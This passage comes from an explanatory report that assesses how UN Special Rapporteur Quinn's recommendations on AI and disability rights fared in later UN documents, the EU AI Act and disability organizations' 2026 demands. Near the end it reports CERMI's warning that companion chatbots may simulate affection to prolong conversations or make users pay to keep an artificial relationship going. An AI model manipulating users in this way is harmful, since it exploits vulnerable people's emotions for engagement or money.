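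Quinn replied indirectly in his closing remarks, saying that the technology offered "unparalleled opportunities to leapfrog obstacles in development", meaning that countries might skip some of the slow steps others had gone through. He added that it could help narrow the gap between cities and the countryside and make government services more personal. In the 2023 speech, he attributed a similar view to the World Bank. He gave no example of a country where this had happened for disabled people.

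The figures since then mostly support the objection, at least for assistive technology. More than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, such as a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a communication app, and nearly one billion of them cannot get one, according to 2022 figures from the World Health Organization and UNICEF in UNRIC's *Building an accessible future for all*. A route-planning app does not help someone who cannot get the wheelchair they need. Disabled people are also less likely than non-disabled people to use the internet. The United Nations reports an average gap of 11 percentage points across 46 countries and territories, with a gap of more than 10 points in 21 of them.

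Cost is another obstacle. The UN note describes many AI tools as unavailable or "simply too expensive", even in some developed countries, though it gives no prices. It cites a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that developers of such tools struggle to raise private money after their first funding. Public money for research is also scarce, and the products are often unprofitable. If this is right, cheaper AI alone will not produce the leap Quinn hoped for, because someone still has to pay to turn prototypes into products that poor people can afford.

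The objection is much weaker for software that makes decisions about people. Someone with no phone or internet connection can still lose a benefit because an official used a computer to assess her. Quinn's study gives an example, although UN Geneva does not record him using it in the debate. Governments in West Africa were introducing biometric identification for national identity projects, and the World Bank had consulted disabled people there about the risks and benefits. Such projects are meant to reach people without legal proof of identity, who are often among the poorest. If the scanner cannot read a person's fingerprints, the technology could directly affect their access to food aid or health care.

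Governments of many poorer countries now show more interest in the subject. On 2 July 2026, China delivered a joint statement on AI and accessibility to the Human Rights Council on behalf of 65 countries. Its supporters included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Sudan and Cambodia, according to People's Daily's *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. The statement called for AI that promotes development, puts people first, gives different groups and countries equal access, and helps close the digital divide. The agency's summary mentions no money or deadlines. All four proposals concern access to AI rather than governments' use of it to decide who receives support.

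## What did Quinn recommend, and what has been done about it?

Quinn addressed his recommendations to governments, companies, national human rights institutions and UN bodies, using much stronger language for some than for others. The list for governments begins "States are encouraged to", so even where he writes "ensure" or "insist", he is only encouraging them. He is firmer with companies, which he says "must" look for and manage harm to disabled people. He is vaguest about intellectual property, where he writes that ways "should be found" to balance it with equality but doesn't say who should find them.

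| Recommendation | Addressed to | Wording | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit discriminatory and harmful uses | States | "Ensure" | The European Union (EU) bans a few uses |
| Suspend the riskiest systems, possibly including facial and emotion recognition | States | "Consider" | The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions |
| Provide reasonable accommodation, including within AI tools | States | "Insist" | Disability organizations are still asking for it |
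| Buy only AI that complies with human rights | States | "Should" | Later UN advice is mostly about accessibility |
| Carry out human rights due diligence that covers disability | States and companies | "Ensure" (states), "must" (companies) | The Human Rights Council encourages impact assessments |
| Buy and use only disability-inclusive AI | UN system | "Should" | The UN has a general accessibility rule but none on AI |
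| Write a general comment on AI | The Committee | "Should consider" | The Committee has announced no plan for one |
| Balance trade and intellectual property rules with equality | Trade organizations, and nobody in particular | "Should" | Later UN recommendations leave it out |

### How Quinn's words reached a UN resolution

Quinn's influence is clearest in the wording of later UN documents. In January 2025 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published *Rights of persons with disabilities and digital technologies and devices*, a study of digital and assistive technology. One paragraph summarizes Quinn's report, citing AI's potential to improve "accessibility, independence and personalized support" and the risks of "exclusion, discrimination and privacy violations".

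Both phrases reappear in the UN Human Rights Council's resolution 61/9, *The rights of persons with disabilities*, adopted on 30 March 2026. Another passage in the resolution is closer to Quinn's text. He wrote in paragraph 30 that AI offered "opportunities for advancing disability rights" but also brought "significant risks for persons with disabilities". The Council used the same words about digital technologies in general.

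The resolution cites four of the Special Rapporteur's reports, but not Quinn's 2022 report. All four date from 2024 or later, so the drafters were probably just citing recent work.

The UN Human Rights Council accepted much of Quinn's description of the problem but committed states to very little. OHCHR had recommended that states "establish and implement" independent bodies to monitor digital government, including its use of AI, and to support accountability for abuses. The Council only encouraged states to set up such bodies and left out accountability for abuses.

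The resolution also encourages "all relevant business enterprises" to assess their impact on human rights, with disabled people taking part. But it singles out companies that provide "disability-inclusive digital technologies" and infrastructure such as transport and housing. A maker of hiring software could reasonably conclude that the request was meant for other companies, although Quinn worried most about software that other people use to judge disabled people. The resolution does not include a moratorium.

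The Council has departed somewhat from Quinn's position on care. It wants assistive technology to reduce "reliance on human support", particularly from women who do unpaid care work. OHCHR recommended this too, but added that human support "remains crucial" for personal assistance and emergencies. The Council did not repeat that caution. Relieving unpaid carers is a reasonable aim, but a government looking for savings could use the Council's wording to justify the cuts in human care that Quinn warned about.

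The 2025 background note for the states that have joined the Convention cites Quinn on biased data, but its recommendations are mostly about access. The United Nations asks governments to set accessibility standards, fund research, teach AI skills and subsidize AI tools for disabled people who cannot afford them. It also asks them to strengthen protection against discrimination, and asks companies to carry out human rights due diligence. The note does not mention a moratorium, trade rules or intellectual property. It largely reverses Quinn's order, which put discrimination first and accessibility second.

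### Has anyone banned or suspended the riskiest systems?

Quinn asked states to consider postponing the use of facial and emotion recognition until they had audited the effects with representative organizations. None of the three later UN documents recommends this. The closest legal equivalent is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

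One of them mentions disability. It prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This might cover an app that manipulates someone with an intellectual disability into spending money. It would not help an applicant rejected by a biased program, because the program did not manipulate her.

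Another ban, closer to Quinn's proposal, prohibits software that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In those settings it is stricter than a moratorium because no audit can lift it, but it does not cover the security checkpoints where Quinn feared that software would misread disabled people. It also may not cover a program that measures eye contact without claiming to detect an emotion.

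The Act treats most software for hiring, school admissions and public benefits as "high-risk", meaning it is legal but regulated. Suppliers must examine their data for bias and make their systems accessible. Organizations that use these systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people. This addresses one of Quinn's main complaints, that people often don't know software was used to assess them.

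These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. In its background note, the United Nations praised the Act but said that enforcement remained a challenge.

None of this shows that Quinn influenced the Act. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, eight months before the date on his report, and Quinn mentions the proposal. It already contained a ban on exploiting disability and a high-risk category for hiring. The ban on emotion recognition came later, but the EU's data protection authorities had called for one in June 2021.

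The Act also leaves a gap in EU discrimination law. After reviewing the EU's record in March 2025, the Committee expressed concern in its *Concluding observations* (2025) that EU anti-discrimination legislation for disabled people covers only employment and vocational training, and that the Commission had announced it would withdraw a proposal for a broader law. If software wrongly refuses a disabled person a loan, that person may therefore have to rely on national discrimination law, which varies by country.

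The Committee's comments on AI in that review were about privacy. It was concerned that assistive devices can reveal a person's disability, and that vital features of some devices are unavailable to users who refuse to share their data. It recommended that assistive technology remain available whatever users decide about their data. It also asked the EU to put accessibility requirements into all its digital legislation.

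### Can an AI tool provide accommodation?

Quinn asks states to insist on reasonable accommodation when organizations use AI, and to have it built into the tools. For example, a testing program could let applicants ask for more time or a different kind of assessment before they start.

He also suggests using AI to flag when someone needs an adjustment, "subject always to the individual's right to privacy". This is risky because, to flag that an applicant may need extra time, the software has to infer from her behaviour that she may be disabled, and an employer could use that inference against her. Showing every applicant the same list of adjustments would avoid the need for this inference, but applicants would still have to be willing to ask.

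Later UN documents contain little about reasonable accommodation in AI. The recommendations in the background note cover accessibility and universal design (making products that as many people as possible can use without adaptation) but do not mention reasonable accommodation. The UN Human Rights Council mentions accommodation only in general terms, without connecting it to AI. This omission matters because accessible design will not meet everyone's needs.

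### Who checks AI before buying it?

Quinn recommends that governments buy AI only if it complies with human rights. This is one of his more practical proposals, because a government can set conditions in its own contracts without waiting for a new law.

The UN gives narrower advice in its later background note, which suggests using procurement rules to require accessible design. Such a rule would not have changed any job seeker's score in the Austrian case. To meet Quinn's condition, a buyer would also have to ask how the software's results differ for disabled people.

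A UN expert group on business and human rights addressed AI more broadly in a June 2025 report. The report explains how the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard, apply when governments and companies buy AI developed by others, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Expert Group issues report clarifying application of Guiding Principles* (2025). Quinn had wanted this group, among others, to continue its work on AI and broaden it to cover disability.

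Quinn also wanted the UN to set an example. The 2019 UN Disability Inclusion Strategy commits UN organizations to including disabled people in their work and reporting on progress, and he asked for a new requirement that any AI they buy or use be disability-inclusive. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Disability Inclusion* records that the UN's chief executives endorsed a replacement strategy in May 2026. This was an obvious opportunity to add the requirement.

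The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations Disability Inclusion Strategy 2.0 (2026-2030)* (2026) never mentions AI. It says procurement policies should require that relevant goods and services are "accessible and do not create new barriers". That could cover AI, and a biased recruitment tool arguably creates a new barrier, but the strategy doesn't tell buyers to test for bias. A new indicator on digital accessibility uses WCAG, an international standard for making websites and other digital content usable by disabled people. A recruitment website could fully meet that standard even if the software behind it marked disabled applicants down.

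Even the general rule may take time to have much effect. UN organizations rated themselves as meeting 42% of the old strategy's requirements in 2024, up from 16% in 2019. An evaluation by the United Nations (2025) found that procurement was among the areas with less progress.

### Must companies look for harm?

Quinn wants companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm before anyone complains. They would do this when they acquire, develop, deploy or operate AI, and before they share or use large amounts of personal data. He also asks governments that pass due diligence laws to make sure those laws cover disability.

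OHCHR repeated the general point in 2025, recommending that technology companies, "guided by State regulation", build due diligence into their operations. The Council only encouraged impact assessments, a weaker step that companies can ignore without penalty.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this before screening applicants with AI, so the requirement largely excludes hiring, the use of AI that Quinn discusses most.

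### Is the Committee writing a general comment on AI?

Quinn asked the Committee to consider a general comment explaining what the Convention requires of states on AI, including how they should regulate companies. The comment could have settled some questions he left open, such as whether employers must plan accommodations before a disabled person applies.

In August 2026 the Committee adopted three general comments. Two are on emergencies (article 11) and one is on political participation (article 29), according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary*. It also adopted guidance on violence and on overlapping forms of discrimination, according to the International Disability Alliance's *CRPD and human rights treaty bodies*.

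The next general comment will probably not be about AI either. In March 2026 the Committee decided to set up a working group to prepare a general comment on international cooperation, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session*. That comment could touch on AI, since article 32 of the Convention covers sharing technology between countries, but it would be poorly suited to explaining discrimination in hiring.

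Lack of time may be part of the reason. The Committee has a growing backlog of reports from states and has asked for a third session each year, while the UN's cash shortage has threatened sign language interpretation and captioning at its meetings. The Committee may also have judged emergencies and political participation more urgent.

Even a general comment on AI would not have ended the argument. In its 2025 review, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said it was still uncertain whether the EU accepted its general comments as authoritative.

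### Does article 30(3) reach secret algorithms?

In paragraph 56, Quinn suggests extending article 30(3) of the Convention from cultural materials, such as books, to secret AI systems. By paragraph 72, without having added any legal authority, he writes more confidently that states "certainly have ample space" under the article to rebalance intellectual property rights in the context of AI.

Quinn's best argument is that states have already accepted that intellectual property rights must sometimes be limited so that disabled people can take part equally in culture, and he sees no reason in principle why this should apply only to culture. His example is the Marrakesh Treaty, which allows authorized organizations to make braille, audio and digital versions of books and share them across borders without the copyright owner's permission.

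But the example also counts against him. Article 30(3) plainly covers books, yet states adopted the Marrakesh Treaty in 2013, seven years after the Convention, to change copyright rules for them. If that change needed a separate treaty, it is hard to see how the article alone could change the rules for software, which it does not mention.

A copyright exception can give a blind reader the permission she needs to convert a book that is already on sale. It would let a rejected applicant copy a company's unpublished code if she had it, but it would not make the company hand it over.

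Article 30(3) also requires states to act "in accordance with international law", a phrase Quinn omits from his quotation. International law includes trade agreements, so a state could not easily use the article to override one.

Quinn is right that some trade agreements protect secrecy, but he overstates their effect when he suggests that they make equal treatment nearly impossible to enforce. The digital trade chapter he cites, from the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, generally prevents governments from demanding source code as a condition of allowing software to be sold. Such rules could obstruct routine inspections before a product goes on sale, but the chapter still lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation or case.

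Article 30(3) therefore works better as a political argument than as a legal basis for disclosure. A state that wants disclosure has a stronger legal basis in the Convention's duties to prevent discrimination by private companies and to provide access to justice. It could require companies to give a regulator their test results, which would often be more useful than code.

The later UN recommendations do not take up Quinn's proposal. OHCHR discusses trade only as a way to make assistive products easier to obtain, through measures on tariffs and technology transfer.

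### What were disability organizations still asking for in late 2026?

CERMI, which represents Spanish disability organizations, was still making many of Quinn's requests when it presented its demands on 16 November 2026 at a meeting of the EU's advisory forum on AI. According to Discapnet's *El CERMI pide a la Unión Europea una inteligencia artificial accesible* (2026), CERMI asked for understandable explanations of automated decisions, a way to complain and real human oversight. It also wanted public services to keep human staff and offline ways to apply.

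The European Commission was then consulting on a template for the assessments under article 27 of the AI Act, with a deadline of 15 January 2027. CERMI wanted the template to mention reasonable accommodation, accessibility and independent living explicitly. This small technical document could matter a good deal, because officials tend to consider the topics listed on the forms they fill in.

Quinn wanted representative organizations involved in AI policy. CERMI's presence at the forum is some progress on consultation, but it does not guarantee influence, and CERMI was still asking for these organizations to take part from the start. Quinn also asked governments to help such organizations build the expertise to monitor AI. The European Disability Forum's *Conference of State Parties to the CRPD* reports that the European AI & Society Fund finances a project that supports the Forum's AI work,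 and that funding cuts were affecting the whole disability movement.

Some of CERMI's demands concern products Quinn did not discuss. AI agents can now fill in forms or deal with an office on a person's behalf, and CERMI wants disabled users to have accessible controls over what the agents do. It also wants evaluators to test the combined effect of agents that work together. It warns that companion chatbots may simulate affection to prolong conversations, or make users pay to keep an artificial relationship going.

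CERMI argues that protection for disabled people should come from how companies design and run these products. It does not want governments to limit anyone's access, autonomy or legal capacity because of a disability.
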